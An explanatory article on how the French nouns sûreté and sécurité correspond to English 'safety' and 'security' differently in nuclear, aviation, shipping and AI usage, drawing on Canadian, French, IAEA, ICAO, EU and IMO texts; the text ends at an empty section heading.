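# French sûreté and sécurité: how their meanings swap between nuclear, aviation and AI texts

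## Two French words for safety and security

French has two nouns, sûreté and sécurité, for what English divides between safety and security. Nuclear regulators match the French words to the English ones one way, aviation authorities match them the other way, and people who write in French about artificial intelligence (AI) have no settled rule. The problem is easy to see in Canada, where federal bodies have official names in both languages.

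The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which regulates reactors, uranium mines and radioactive materials, is called the Commission canadienne de sûreté nucléaire in French, with sûreté for "Safety". The Canadian Air Transport Security Authority, which is responsible for screening passengers and baggage at 89 airports, is the Administration canadienne de la sûreté du transport aérien, with sûreté for "Security". The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI systems, is the Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, which uses sécurité for "Safety" where the nuclear regulator uses sûreté.

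Parliament fixed the first two names by statute, in section 8 of the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Safety and Control Act* (1997) and section 5 of its *Canadian Air Transport Security Authority Act* (2002). The nuclear regulator's own pages, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Mandate* in English and the Commission canadienne de sûreté nucléaire's *Réaliser notre vision* in French, also pair "safety" with "sûreté". The airport authority (CATSA in English, ACSTA in French) consistently pairs "security" with "sûreté". According to ACSTA's *Rapport annuel de 2025* (2025), its one core responsibility is to provide "une sûreté efficace, efficiente et uniforme" at designated airports. The matching sentence in CATSA's *Corporate Profile and Mandated Activities* has "effective, efficient, and consistent security".

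The AI institute's English name is the heading of its official page, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, where the contact address joins the English and French acronyms as CAISI-ICSIA. The same department, Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada (2024), gave the French name, which uses sécurité, when it announced the launch on 12 November 2024. That day's English announcement, the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), has the right name in its headline, but its quotation from the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, begins with "The Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security", a body that does not exist. In the French announcement the minister uses the correct French name, so someone probably translated the quotation from French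 and picked the English word that looks like sécurité. The word order also suggests a translation, since "Institute" comes before "Artificial Intelligence", as it does in French.

The two conventions sometimes appear at the same event. In April 2005 the airport authority, ACSTA, held a federal forum "sur la sûreté" for delegates from 12 departments and agencies. ACSTA reported at the time that the nuclear commission had helped to organise it. Both organisations had sûreté in their names, but it meant security in the airport authority's name and safety in the nuclear commission's.

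### Accidents and attacks

Safety is protection against unintended harm from accidents, failures and errors, while security is protection against deliberate hostile acts such as sabotage, theft, terrorism or hacking. The distinction depends on the cause of the harm, not on how bad it is or who suffers it. A seat belt is a safety device because it protects a driver who skids on ice, while a front-door lock is a security device because it keeps burglars out.

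Some cases involve both safety and security. Suppose somebody cuts the brake line of a parked car and the driver later runs off the road. The crash looks exactly like one caused by a corroded brake line, and safety measures such as the seat belt and the roadside barrier reduce the injuries just as well. A locked garage, which is a security measure, would have prevented the crash. An investigator who looks only at the wreck may not be able to tell whether safety or security failed.

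France's official terminology has the same overlap. FranceTerme, the government's database of recommended terms, has entries from September 2013 for both words as used in industry. *Sécurité industrielle* covers measures to prevent accidents or limit their consequences. *Sûreté industrielle*, whose English equivalent is "industrial security", covers measures to prevent malicious acts, from inside or outside the site, and also to limit the consequences of accidents. The two terms cover different kinds of prevention, but both include limiting the consequences of accidents.

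Many languages use one everyday word for both safety and security, such as Sicherheit in German, seguridad in Spanish and säkerhet in Swedish. French has two nouns, as English does, but everyday speakers never reserved one for accidents and the other for attacks.

### One Latin word, two French nouns

Both nouns come from the Latin securitas, "absence of worries". The older form of sûreté was seureté, while sécurité stayed much closer to the Latin spelling. Linguists call such a pair a doublet, two words in one language that descend from the same source by different routes.

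In *Pour une histoire du sentiment de sécurité*, the historian Jean Delumeau (1985) traced when sécurité became distinct from sûreté. He found an isolated first record of sécurité in 1190, but thought the word properly emerged only from about 1480 and stayed fairly rare until the poet Malherbe took it up in the early seventeenth century. In 1647 the grammarian Vaugelas predicted that sécurité would one day be very common, because no other single word expressed an assured confidence. He had heard even ladies of the court use it. By the end of the century another grammarian, Nicolas Andry de Boisregard, thought that only a foreigner could object to the word.

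French speakers adopted the new word, sécurité, to name a feeling. According to Delumeau, it referred to the belief, well founded or not, that one is out of danger, while sûreté referred mostly to facts, such as precautions, guarantees, a place where nobody fears attack, or a firm step. Furetière's dictionary illustrated sécurité with a man who has many enemies but does not run away, and whose sécurité people admire. Writers did not always respect the difference. Montaigne wrote sécurité in one passage where Delumeau reads the sense as sûreté, and Racine used sûreté for a state of mind.

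This early division does not separate accidents from attacks. A place could have sûreté because its floor was solid or because its gate was strong. A translator therefore cannot use etymology to predict which noun a nuclear inspector or an airport manager will use, and there is little basis for arguing that one field has kept the "true" meaning of sûreté. GAENA's *Sûreté et sécurité nucléaire* (2024), a note on French nuclear usage, similarly says that the words mean the same thing by etymology and that practice has given them meanings that vary with company culture.

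The English words have a similar history. Delumeau finds *safety* in use from the twelfth century, with meanings that included *sûreté*, *sécurité* and even salvation. *Security* became prominent only with the Renaissance, chiefly meaning freedom from fear and care. The modern English distinction between safety from accidents and security against attacks also came later, and English speakers outside the technical fields do not always observe it.

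Sûreté also has older senses that don't come from any sector's conventions. The 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen lists sûreté as a natural right, along with liberty, property and resistance to oppression. There it means protection of the person, including from arbitrary arrest by the state. The word also became a name for police forces, and Quebec's provincial police is still called the Sûreté du Québec.

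### Everyday French

In general French, the two nouns are nearly interchangeable. *Synonyms of sécurité*, from the dictionary publisher Le Robert, defines sécurité as both a confident state of mind and a situation without real danger, and lists en sûreté as a synonym of en sécurité. So the seventeenth-century distinction between fact and feeling has largely disappeared, and sécurité now covers both.

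*Différence entre sécurité, sûreté et sécuritaire*, a guidance article from the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF), the Quebec government's language office, treats sécurité and sûreté as synonyms when they mean the absence of risk or threat. It adds that sécurité is now much more common and has replaced sûreté in many uses. In its examples, a little girl asleep in her father's arms, a woman who has gone indoors to avoid a bear, and jewels in a fake electrical socket can all be either en sécurité or en sûreté. Both nouns fit the jewels, which are hidden from thieves, and the woman avoiding the bear, so the choice between them does not depend on hostile intent.

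Sûreté keeps some ground of its own in the OQLF's account. It can mean that an object works reliably, as with the tyres of a car, or that somebody's hand is steady. Otherwise it survives in fixed phrases, where a speaker has to know which noun belongs:

- allumette de sûreté (safety match) and épingle de sûreté (safety pin);
- ceinture de sécurité (seat belt) and équipement de sécurité (safety equipment);
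- agent de sécurité (security guard).

No rule determines which of these terms take *sûreté* and which take *sécurité*. A safety pin and a seat belt both guard against accidents, but the pin takes *sûreté* and the belt takes *sécurité*. A security guard also takes *sécurité*, although the guard is there to deal with hostile people. The catch that stops a gun from firing by accident can be called a *cran de sécurité* or a *cran de sûreté*. The OQLF sensibly advises consulting a dictionary in doubtful cases.

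The article does not record the nuclear and aviation conventions. A translator who relied on it alone would feel free to swap sûreté nucléaire and sécurité nucléaire for style, but doing so would change the meaning of a regulator's document.

The separate term bank of the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF) goes further, at least for intelligent transport systems. In that field, it defines *sûreté* as the state that results from protecting people and property against inappropriate or malicious acts or sabotage, and gives "security" as the English equivalent. According to a note, the two nouns have very precise meanings in this field, although everyday speakers of both French and English generally treat safety and security as synonyms. The term bank's general entry for *sûreté* is less helpful. It also gives "security" as the English equivalent, but one of its examples is *soupape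 de sûreté*, which in English is a "safety valve".

### Sécuritaire, sûr and the adjective problem

In Quebec French, the adjective sécuritaire describes something that protects people effectively and presents little or no danger. The Office québécois de la langue française notes that this sense is particular to Quebec, so it can mislead readers from elsewhere. In the Office's example, workers wear chaussures de sécurité (protective shoes) so that they can work de façon sécuritaire (safely).

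Sécuritaire can mean "secure" as well as "safe". The Office québécois de la langue française's *L'emprunt déconseillé sécure* discourages sécure, which Quebec speakers borrowed from the English "secure", and lists sécuritaire among the words to use instead. Readers therefore cannot tell from the adjective alone whether the writer had accidents or attacks in mind.

Federal writers use sécuritaire interchangeably with sûr, the adjective that goes with sûreté. In the French announcement of the AI institute, Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada translated "safe" as sécuritaires in the line under the headline and as sûrs a little further down, both times about the development of AI. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, writes in the Gouvernement du Canada's national AI strategy that Canadians want "une IA sûre, fiable et souveraine", but the noun a few lines earlier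 is sécurité, so IA sûre does not imply that the matching noun is sûreté.

### Two nouns in one statute

Canada's bilingual statutes contain both the technical and the everyday uses, with an official French counterpart for each English phrase. In Canada's nuclear Act, "safety" is sûreté in the title and in the Commission's name. But in section 9, on the Commission's objects, "health and safety of persons" is santé et sécurité des personnes. Sécurité is also the Act's word for "security", both in sécurité nationale ("national security") in the same section and in section 49, on offences against security at a nuclear facility. The Act's definition of a vehicle cites the Railway Safety Act, whose French title, Loi sur la sécurité ferroviaire, uses sécurité for "safety" where the nuclear Act's title uses sûreté.

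The Government of Canada's aviation Act is also inconsistent. It uses sûreté for "air transport security", but section 27 uses sécurité du public for "safety of the public", and section 32 uses sécurité publique for "public security". Section 28 mentions the Minister of Public Safety, whose French title is ministre de la Sécurité publique. "Public safety" and "public security" are therefore the same phrase in French within a few sections of each other, and nobody could recover the English from the French alone. The Act also mentions an earlier body, the Air Transport Security Corporation, whose French name, Société de sécurité du transport aérien, used sécurité for aviation security.

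The drafters reserved sûreté for each sector's technical term, which means accident prevention in the nuclear Act and protection against attack in the aviation Act. In general phrases about the public, persons or the nation, they used sécurité whether the English word was "safety" or "security".

AI has no comparable technical term in French, and such a term would not easily cover the Canadian institute's work. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists among its concerns the hostile acts of impersonation and fraud, as well as systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight even without a hostile person involved. Sécurité, in its broad sense of protection against both accidents and malicious acts, suits that range quite well. The name of France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, also includes sécurité.

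The table lists the usual pairings. The title of the International Atomic Energy Agency's French glossary shows the international nuclear pairing, naming sûreté and sécurité side by side as separate subjects (AIEA, the agency's French abbreviation, 2022).

| Field | French for safety | French for security |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday French | sécurité, sometimes sûreté | sécurité, sometimes sûreté |
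| Nuclear, international usage | sûreté | sécurité |
| Nuclear, French law | sûreté | no separate noun; sécurité covers accidents and malicious acts together |
| Aviation | sécurité | sûreté |
| Industrial sites, FranceTerme | sécurité | sûreté |
| Intelligent transport, OQLF term bank | sécurité | sûreté |
| AI | no single rule; sécurité in the Canadian institute's name | no single rule |

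## Nuclear usage: sûreté means accident prevention

In nuclear French, sûreté means safety, both in French law and in the French publications of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna agency that publishes international nuclear standards. The two use sécurité differently. In French law, sécurité nucléaire covers sûreté and several other kinds of protection, such as protection against theft and sabotage. In the IAEA's French publications, it means only security.

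### The definitions in French law

Parliament defined both terms in article 1 of the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006* (2006), a law on transparency and sécurité in nuclear matters. (The Journal officiel is the French government's gazette.) Sûreté nucléaire is the set of technical and organisational measures for preventing accidents or limiting their effects. It applies to nuclear installations from design to dismantling, and to the transport of radioactive substances. Sécurité nucléaire has four components:

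- sûreté nucléaire itself;
- radiation protection (radioprotection);
- the prevention of malicious acts and the fight against them;
- civil protection (sécurité civile) after an accident.

Sûreté is therefore only one part of sécurité, which also includes, for example, the guard at a power station's gate and the prefect's plan for protecting people nearby after an accident.

GAENA, a group of retired staff from France's atomic energy commission, lists four functions of sûreté: keeping exposure to radiation to a minimum, avoiding contamination, avoiding an uncontrolled chain reaction and removing residual heat. In a pressurised water reactor, three successive barriers separate the radioactive fuel from the environment. They are the sealed metal cladding around the fuel, the leaktight primary circuit and a containment building of prestressed concrete.

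These barriers also limit the damage from sabotage, but the 2006 definition of sûreté mentions only accidents. Malicious acts are a separate item on the list.

The definitions are now in article L. 591-1 of the Environment Code. According to ASN (2018), then the nuclear regulator, an ordinance of 5 January 2012 created the code's provisions on nuclear transparency and sécurité. Article 1 of the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24* (2024) has since widened the definition of sûreté by adding a more general aim, protecting human health and the environment, to the wording about accidents. Malicious acts still have their own place under sécurité, although the new aim, taken alone, could extend to protecting the public from a saboteur. Parliament added the aim only to the paragraph on sûreté and did not change the list of sécurité's components.

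### Two French terms, one English equivalent

Official French definitions of sûreté nucléaire and sécurité nucléaire existed before the 2006 law. The Commission générale de terminologie et de néologie's *Vocabulaire de l'ingénierie nucléaire* (2006), a booklet of recommended terms for professionals, teachers and translators, includes entries for both that date from the Journal officiel of 3 August 2000. State services and public institutions must use the recommended terms in place of foreign ones.

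The booklet defines sûreté much as the law does, as the measures that ensure normal operation, prevent accidents or limit their effects, and also the state that results from those measures. It defines sécurité more broadly, as the protection of people and property against dangers, nuisances or inconveniences of any kind ("dangers, nuisances ou gênes de toute nature") from nuclear installations and radioactive substances. According to a note, sécurité implies sûreté. The broad sense of sécurité, which includes sûreté, was thus already official in 2000, although the definition did not mention malicious acts. Parliament added an explicit reference to them in 2006.

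The booklet's English equivalents are less helpful. It gives "nuclear safety" for both terms, and a second note says that English does not distinguish the two notions. This is wrong in general, since English also has "nuclear security". The note is right in the narrower sense that English has no single noun covering sûreté, radiation protection and the rest, and the terminologists presumably settled for the nearest word.

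The date may also be part of the reason, since nuclear security was a smaller subject in 2000 than it later became. According to AIEA (the IAEA under its French initials), the agency published guidelines on the physical protection of nuclear material in 1975 but adopted its first Nuclear Security Plan only in 2002. It then extended the subject to areas such as computer security and radioactive material outside regulatory control.

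The umbrella sense also appears in the booklet's subject labels. The entries for sûreté nucléaire, safety analysis and containment barriers all belong to the subfield "Sécurité nucléaire". Translating this label as "nuclear security" would misclassify containment barriers, such as the walls of a reactor building, as protection against theft.

### The IAEA's narrower sécurité

In the IAEA's French glossary (AIEA, 2007), the English term "safety" appears under sûreté and "security" under sécurité. Sûreté nucléaire means achieving proper operating conditions and preventing accidents or mitigating their consequences, to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks. Sécurité nucléaire means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and other malicious acts.

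The agency's definition of sûreté is close to the one in French law, but its definition of sécurité corresponds to only one of the four components of sécurité in that law, protection against malicious acts. The agency groups radiation protection with sûreté under the heading "protection et sûreté". The table compares the two systems.

| Measure | French law | IAEA French |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a reactor core cool | sûreté, as part of sécurité | sûreté |
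| Limiting workers' radiation doses | radioprotection, as part of sécurité | radioprotection, grouped with sûreté |
| Guarding nuclear material against theft | action against malicious acts, as part of sécurité | sécurité |
| Protecting the public after a reactor accident | sécurité civile, as part of sécurité | sûreté |

Article 1 of the 2006 law makes the State responsible for the rules on sécurité nucléaire: "L'État définit la réglementation en matière de sécurité nucléaire." Under the law's own definition, those rules cover reactor cooling, workers' doses, armed guards and emergency plans. A reader using the IAEA's definition would think they covered only protection against thieves and saboteurs.

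None of the obvious English translations of *sécurité nucléaire* is perfect. "Nuclear security" looks most like the French but has the IAEA's meaning, which leaves out most of the State's responsibilities. "Nuclear safety", the official vocabulary's equivalent, covers accident prevention but leaves out protection against malicious acts. "Nuclear safety and security" is probably the best short version, although readers may not realise that it also includes radiation protection and civil protection. A legal translation should probably give the French term and its definition.

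In both its 2007 glossary and the current one, the IAEA warns users, especially those who draft national laws, that terms may have other meanings in treaties and in other organisations' publications. It also notes in the current glossary that sécurité in general covers subjects such as energy, food and water security. The agency often shortens sécurité nucléaire to sécurité, but the glossary mentions this only for publications on nuclear security, where the subject is already clear.

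### How the IAEA's French changed

The agency once used sécurité to mean safety as well. Its old Safety Series was called the collection Sécurité in French, although the titles within it used sûreté. In 1989, for example, the agency published its French codes on the siting, design and operation of nuclear power plants in this series, each one a "Code pour la sûreté des centrales nucléaires". It still used the series name in 1997, for the French edition of its basic standards on radiation protection.

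The IAEA now publishes its safety standards in a series called Normes de sûreté, but an older series was called "collection Sécurité". In 2006 the agency began its Nuclear Security Series, called "collection Sécurité nucléaire" in French. A French bibliography can therefore list a reactor design code and a guide to preventing theft under nearly identical series names, and a translator has to know that sécurité means safety in the older name and security in the newer one.

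The agency's departments changed in a similar way. The agency created a Département de la sûreté nucléaire in 1996 and added a Bureau de la sécurité nucléaire to it in 2004. By 2007 the department was called the Département de la sûreté et de la sécurité nucléaires.

The French glossaries followed, with a gap in their coverage of sécurité. The 2007 edition, a Glossaire de sûreté, had an entry for sécurité and several explanatory notes on it. For the next edition, AIEA (2018), the agency removed the nuclear security terms until it could revise and harmonise them. The French version of that edition appeared only in July 2021, and it lacked the agency's definition of sécurité, the word French readers were most likely to confuse with sûreté.

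The agency's glossary now has both nouns in its title, *Glossaire de la sûreté et de la sécurité nucléaires*. The agency published it in February 2024 as the French version of a 2022 interim edition. It describes some of the glossary's terms as unsettled, particularly in nuclear security, and plans another revision.

The agency also changed what it counted as sécurité. Its 2007 note on the difference between the two nouns associated sécurité with malicious human acts and negligence, while the corresponding 2024 note mentions only deliberate acts. If a technician forgot to lock a store of radioactive sources, the lapse itself would be a matter of sécurité under the 2007 note. Under the 2024 note, the concern would be what somebody might deliberately do because the door was open. The newer wording is closer to the ordinary English distinction between safety and security.

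Even the 2007 glossary translates the general phrase "health and safety" inconsistently. Its definition of sabotage, which comes from a convention on the physical protection of nuclear material, uses "la santé et à la sécurité du personnel ou du public". Two pages later, its definition of an emergency uses "la santé et la sûreté des personnes". The convention's wording is the everyday French phrase, also found in Canada's nuclear Act. In the definition of an emergency, the translators seem to have used the technical noun out of habit. In the 2024 glossary, the agency avoids the problem in that definition by referring to people's life and health.

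### Sabotage, secrecy and the cause of harm

The IAEA is consistent in its pairing but acknowledges that the boundary between sûreté and sécurité is not sharp. Sécurité concerns malicious acts, while sûreté concerns harm from radiation whatever the cause. The agency even counts unauthorised acts, including malicious ones, among "accidents" in the introduction to its 2007 glossary, and a similar footnote appears in the 2024 glossary. Its use of sûreté is therefore somewhat wider than protection against harm caused without hostile intent.

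Suppose a saboteur gets into a power station and damages a cooling pump. The fence, guards and alarm meant to stop the intruder belong to sécurité. The spare pump and the containment building belong to sûreté, because they limit the damage regardless of who caused it. If radioactive material escapes, the response to the radiological consequences also falls under sûreté in the 2007 glossary. If the intruder had stolen nuclear material instead, recovering it would fall under sécurité. French law places the whole episode under one term, sécurité nucléaire, and makes distinctions only between the components of that term.

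Some measures serve both sûreté and sécurité. The 2007 glossary includes a diagram of the two as overlapping areas and uses the phrase "sécurité pour la sûreté" (security for safety) for these measures. Access control, for example, keeps a thief away from a radioactive source and also keeps out a cleaner who has taken a wrong turning. The agency's entry on the sécurité of radioactive sources likewise covers unauthorised access whatever the person intended or knew.

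The two fields also differ in openness and method. According to the AIEA, sûreté is transparent, and specialists study it with probabilistic analysis, which estimates how likely equipment is to fail and what would follow. Sécurité is confidential, and specialists rely on judgements about the threat. Other engineers can use a valve's published failure rate, but details of a weak point in a fence would help intruders. Intruders also choose where to strike, so past failure rates are a poor guide to future attacks.

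The title of the 2006 law pairs "la transparence" with "la sécurité" in nuclear matters. In French law, sécurité includes reactor accidents and radiation doses, and the public has good reason to want information about both. The title looks strange to readers who have learned the IAEA's vocabulary, because security in the agency's sense is a subject that officials keep confidential.

The drafters were more careful where they gave the public a right to information. Venot's (2006) report on the bill for the National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires économiques*, lists the relevant chapter in its table of contents as a right to information "en matière de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection". This wording leaves out malicious acts, which the broader word "sécurité" in the law's title would have included.

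### The names of French nuclear bodies

Sûreté has been in the names of French nuclear bodies for decades. GAENA's *Contrôle des activités nucléaires* dates the founding of an advisory council, the Conseil supérieur de la sûreté et de l'information nucléaires, to 1973. France's atomic energy commission also had a technical institute called the Institut de protection et de sûreté nucléaire. The institute advised the regulator, which was awkward because the regulator also had to inspect the commission, which ran nuclear installations.

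Venot traces the later names to a report that Jean-Yves Le Déaut, another member of the Assembly, gave the Prime Minister in July 1998. Le Déaut found the French system too complicated, partly because it separated sûreté from radiation protection. He proposed taking the institute out of the atomic energy commission and creating an "autorité unique, crédible et indépendante de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire".

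The government carried out the plan in stages:

- In 2001 Parliament created the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), a separate public body for technical expertise. It did so in a law whose title is about an agency for "sécurité sanitaire environnementale" (environmental health protection), so both nouns were at work in the same statute.
- The independent regulator took longer. The government of the day gave up the idea after an unfavourable opinion from the Conseil d'État, its legal adviser, and a later government revived it in February 2006. In the bill the new body was the Haute autorité de sûreté nucléaire. It became the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN).
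- On 1 January 2025 the two organisations merged. The result, as ASNR (2025) announced the next day, is the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection. Le Déaut had suggested almost the same name 26 years earlier, with the two subjects in the opposite order.

In the English version of the announcement, ASNR (2025) calls itself the "French Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection", translating sûreté as "safety". The name covers two of the four components of sécurité nucléaire and does not mention malicious acts or civil protection. The announcement also lists nuclear safety and radiation protection as the fields for the authority's research, expert appraisal, training and public information. "Autorité de sécurité nucléaire" would have suggested a much broader role to a French lawyer.

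The Haut comité pour la transparence et l'information sur la sécurité nucléaire is a prominent exception to this naming pattern. It replaced the old advisory council under the 2006 law, and the word in the name changed from sûreté to sécurité. GAENA describes the council's tasks as similar to the committee's but less extensive. The broader noun therefore suits the broader task, though this may not be why it was chosen. Both nouns appear in article 5 of the 2024 law, which requires the authority for sûreté to inform the committee on sécurité about its research programmes. Using "security" in the committee's English name would wrongly suggest that the authority was reporting to a body concerned with terrorism.

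The original reason for choosing sûreté is poorly documented. Venot defines sûreté nucléaire in passing as the prevention of accidents, and the terminology commission also defined the word, but neither explains why it was chosen. In everyday use, sûreté can describe things that work reliably, so engineers may have found it suitable for a reactor that behaves as it should. Or officials may have wanted sécurité for the whole field and needed a different noun for the technical part. Both explanations are guesses. The IAEA used to publish codes on sûreté in a collection called Sécurité, which suggests that usage settled gradually, without any single decision.

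### Switzerland's nuclear sécurité

Nuclear French does not always use sûreté for "safety". Switzerland's regulator is called the Inspection fédérale de la sécurité nucléaire (IFSN) in French and the Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate in English, so its French name uses sécurité for "safety", as aviation French does. The French authority and the Canadian nuclear commission both have sûreté in their names.

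The German name, Eidgenössisches Nuklearsicherheitsinspektorat, is a likely source of the difference, because sécurité is the more natural French match for the equally broad Sicherheit. The nuclear meaning of sûreté depends on the institution as well as the subject. A reader who applied the IAEA's pairing to the Swiss name would mistake a reactor safety inspectorate for a security agency.

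## Aviation and shipping: sûreté means protection against attack

In aviation French, sécurité means safety and sûreté means security, the reverse of how the IAEA uses them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, or OACI in French), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide standards for air transport, uses the terms this way in its French publications. European Union (EU) aviation law and international shipping rules also use them this way.

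ICAO publishes its standards as annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the organisation. Annex 17 deals with security and Annex 19 with safety. ICAO adopted Annex 17 in six languages, including French, and invites each State to choose one of these texts for its national rules, so a French-speaking State can copy ICAO's French terms straight into its own law.

### Baggage screening and sûreté

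ICAO's *Annex 17 Aviation Security* (2022) is titled *Annexe 17, Sûreté de l’aviation* (2022) in French, with sûreté translating "security". The French edition defines sûreté de l'aviation as the protection of civil aviation against "actes d'intervention illicite" (acts of unlawful interference) through a combination of measures, people and equipment. Its open-ended list of such acts includes hijacking an aircraft, destroying one in service, taking hostages on board or at an airport, using an aircraft to kill people, and passing on false information that endangers a flight.

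The most familiar example is baggage screening, called inspection-filtrage in French. It is the use of technical or other means to detect weapons, explosives and anything else someone could use for an unlawful act. An officer who looks for a bomb in an X-ray image of a suitcase is carrying out a contrôle de sûreté (security control). Beyond the checkpoint, the most sensitive parts of the airport are called zones de sûreté à accès réglementé (security restricted areas).

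The same object can be a matter of sûreté or sécurité, depending on the purpose of the person carrying it. ICAO's list covers bringing a dangerous substance on board "à des fins criminelles", for criminal purposes. Suppose two passengers each pack a canister of camping gas. One plans to start a fire on board, which is a matter of sûreté. The other forgot to unpack the canister after a holiday, so it falls under Annex 18, on dangerous goods, whose French title begins with "Sécurité du transport aérien". The officer at the X-ray machine may find both canisters but will not necessarily know which one was packed to start a fire.

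### Runway maintenance and sécurité

ICAO's Annex 19, titled *Safety Management* in its current English edition (2025), is called *Gestion de la sécurité* in French. ICAO defines sécurité as a state in which the risks of aviation activities that involve or directly support the operation of aircraft are controlled and reduced to an acceptable level. Under this definition, somebody must find the risks, judge how serious they are and reduce them, but accidents can still happen.

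ICAO's *Plan pour la sécurité de l’aviation dans le monde* (2025), the global safety plan for 2026 to 2028, gives the French vocabulary for this work. A *danger* (hazard) is a situation or object that could cause an accident or incident, or contribute to one. A *risque de sécurité* (safety risk) is the expected likelihood and severity of the consequences.

Protecting aircraft from a slippery runway is a matter of sécurité, since nobody involved means any harm. Landing aircraft leave rubber on the runway, which makes the surface slippery in the rain. The slippery surface is the hazard, and one possible consequence is that an aircraft runs off the end. Scrubbing away the rubber makes this less likely, and a clear strip of ground beyond the runway makes it less harmful if it happens.

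The plan treats five types of event as carrying a high risk of deaths: running off the runway (sortie de piste), mid-air collision, loss of control in flight, flying a working aircraft into the ground, and incursion sur piste, when somebody or something is on the runway that should not be there. A maintenance van that turns onto the runway by mistake is a problem of sécurité, while protesters who break through the fence and run onto it are a problem of sûreté. The pilot of an approaching aircraft faces much the same danger in both cases.

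Switzerland's civil aviation office (OFAC) also uses sécurité to mean safety at airports. In its *Guide AD I-005 F*, an incident is an event, short of an accident, that compromises or could compromise "la sécurité de l'exploitation" (the safety of operations). The Swiss nuclear inspectorate also uses sécurité for "safety" in its name, so the two Swiss regulators use the word the same way, whereas the IAEA and ICAO use it differently from each other.

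ICAO runs parallel programmes for the two subjects, and their French names follow the rule:

| English name | French name |
|---|---|
| Global Aviation Safety Plan (GASP) | Plan pour la sécurité de l'aviation dans le monde |
| Global Aviation Security Plan (GASeP) | Plan mondial pour la sûreté de l'aviation |
| Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) | Programme universel d'audits de supervision de la sécurité |
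| Universal Security Audit Programme (USAP) | Programme universel d'audits de sûreté |

ICAO keeps the English abbreviations in its French texts, so the *Plan mondial pour la sûreté de l’aviation* is abbreviated GASeP, which differs by one letter from GASP, the abbreviation for the safety plan. A French reader who misses the "e" will confuse the two plans. The best way to tell them apart is by the nouns in their full titles, *sûreté* for security and *sécurité* for safety.

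The adjectives do not match the nouns in meaning. In the foreword to the safety plan, ICAO's aim is for every flight to be "sûr et sécurisé", which corresponds to "safe and secure" in English. Sûr means safe here, although ICAO uses the related noun sûreté for security, and sécurisé means secure, although ICAO uses sécurité for safety. A translator who derived the adjectives from ICAO's nouns would get them the wrong way round.

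### The same pairing in EU law

In early 2008 the EU adopted two aviation regulations within three weeks of each other, one using sécurité and the other sûreté. Regulation 216/2008, of 20 February, has the French name of the EU's aviation safety agency in its title: "Agence européenne de la sécurité aérienne". The European Commission (2012) cites that title in the French preamble to its rules of the air. The agency's current name, Agence de l'Union européenne pour la sécurité aérienne, still uses sécurité for "safety". The French text of the current regulation on its work (European Union, 2018) begins by calling for a high and uniform level of "sécurité de l'aviation civile".

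The other regulation is the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) on "civil aviation security", which is "sûreté de l'aviation civile" in the French title. According to the European Commission's *Rapport annuel 2025 concernant la mise en œuvre du règlement* (2026), the regulation is meant to prevent acts of unlawful interference with civil aviation, so as to protect people and property. In 2025 the Commission had seven full-time inspecteurs de la sûreté de l'aviation, who check airports' protection against attack, not the condition of their runways.

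The European Commission's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2005), the draft that led to the 2008 regulation, defines sûreté aérienne as the combination of measures, people and equipment intended to protect civil aviation against acts of unlawful interference. This is close to ICAO's definition. The draft is also meant to give EU countries a common interpretation of Annex 17.

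Even so, the drafters sometimes used sécurité instead of sûreté. Article 10 of the proposal requires each airport to have a programme for protection against attack. It is a "programme de sûreté" in the heading and second paragraph, but a "programme de sécurité" in the first. Several recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of the text, also use sécurité for standards that are clearly about security. The explanatory memorandum uses "agents de sécurité" for armed officers on aircraft, whereas ICAO's term is "agent de sûreté en vol".

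The European Parliament's English and French summaries of the adopted regulation each contain one wrong term. *Civil aviation security* (2008) gives the purpose as common rules on civil aviation "safety", directly below a title that uses "security". *Sécurité de l'aviation civile* (2008) has the wrong noun in its title but correctly describes the aim as stronger rules on "sûreté aérienne". Both summaries quote the regulation's full title correctly, and that official title is a better guide than a web page heading when the terms conflict.

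Hacking is a hostile act, so aviation French ought to class protection against it as sûreté, but usage varies. In ICAO's French list of amendments to Annex 17, the entry for a 2016 revision uses the word cybersûreté. The European Commission instead writes cybersécurité in its report on the sûreté regulation. Under that heading it counts about 9,200 incidents across the aviation sector worldwide in 2025, including ransomware and stolen data. The Commission was probably using the ordinary French word for the protection of computers, so its choice of word doesn't imply that the incidents were accidents.

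### Ships and ports

In shipping, as in aviation, sûreté means protection against attack. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code in December 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its French name is Code international pour la sûreté des navires et des installations portuaires. Under the code, a ship has an agent de sûreté (security officer), and governments set one of three niveaux de sûreté (security levels) according to the threat.

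The IMO had a separate code for safe management, whose short French name is Code international de gestion de la sécurité. The sûreté code covers checking visitors' identity papers at the gangway, while the sécurité code covers making sure that the crew know how to deal with an engine-room fire.

The clearest maritime example is in SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. When the IMO added the new rules in 2002, it split one chapter into two. Chapter XI-1 contains special measures "pour renforcer la sécurité maritime", and chapter XI-2 contains special measures "pour renforcer la sûreté maritime". Here "sécurité" corresponds to English "safety" and "sûreté" to "security". The treaty's French title uses neither noun, since "Safety of Life at Sea" is rendered as "sauvegarde (safeguarding) de la vie humaine en mer".

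### Sécurité came first

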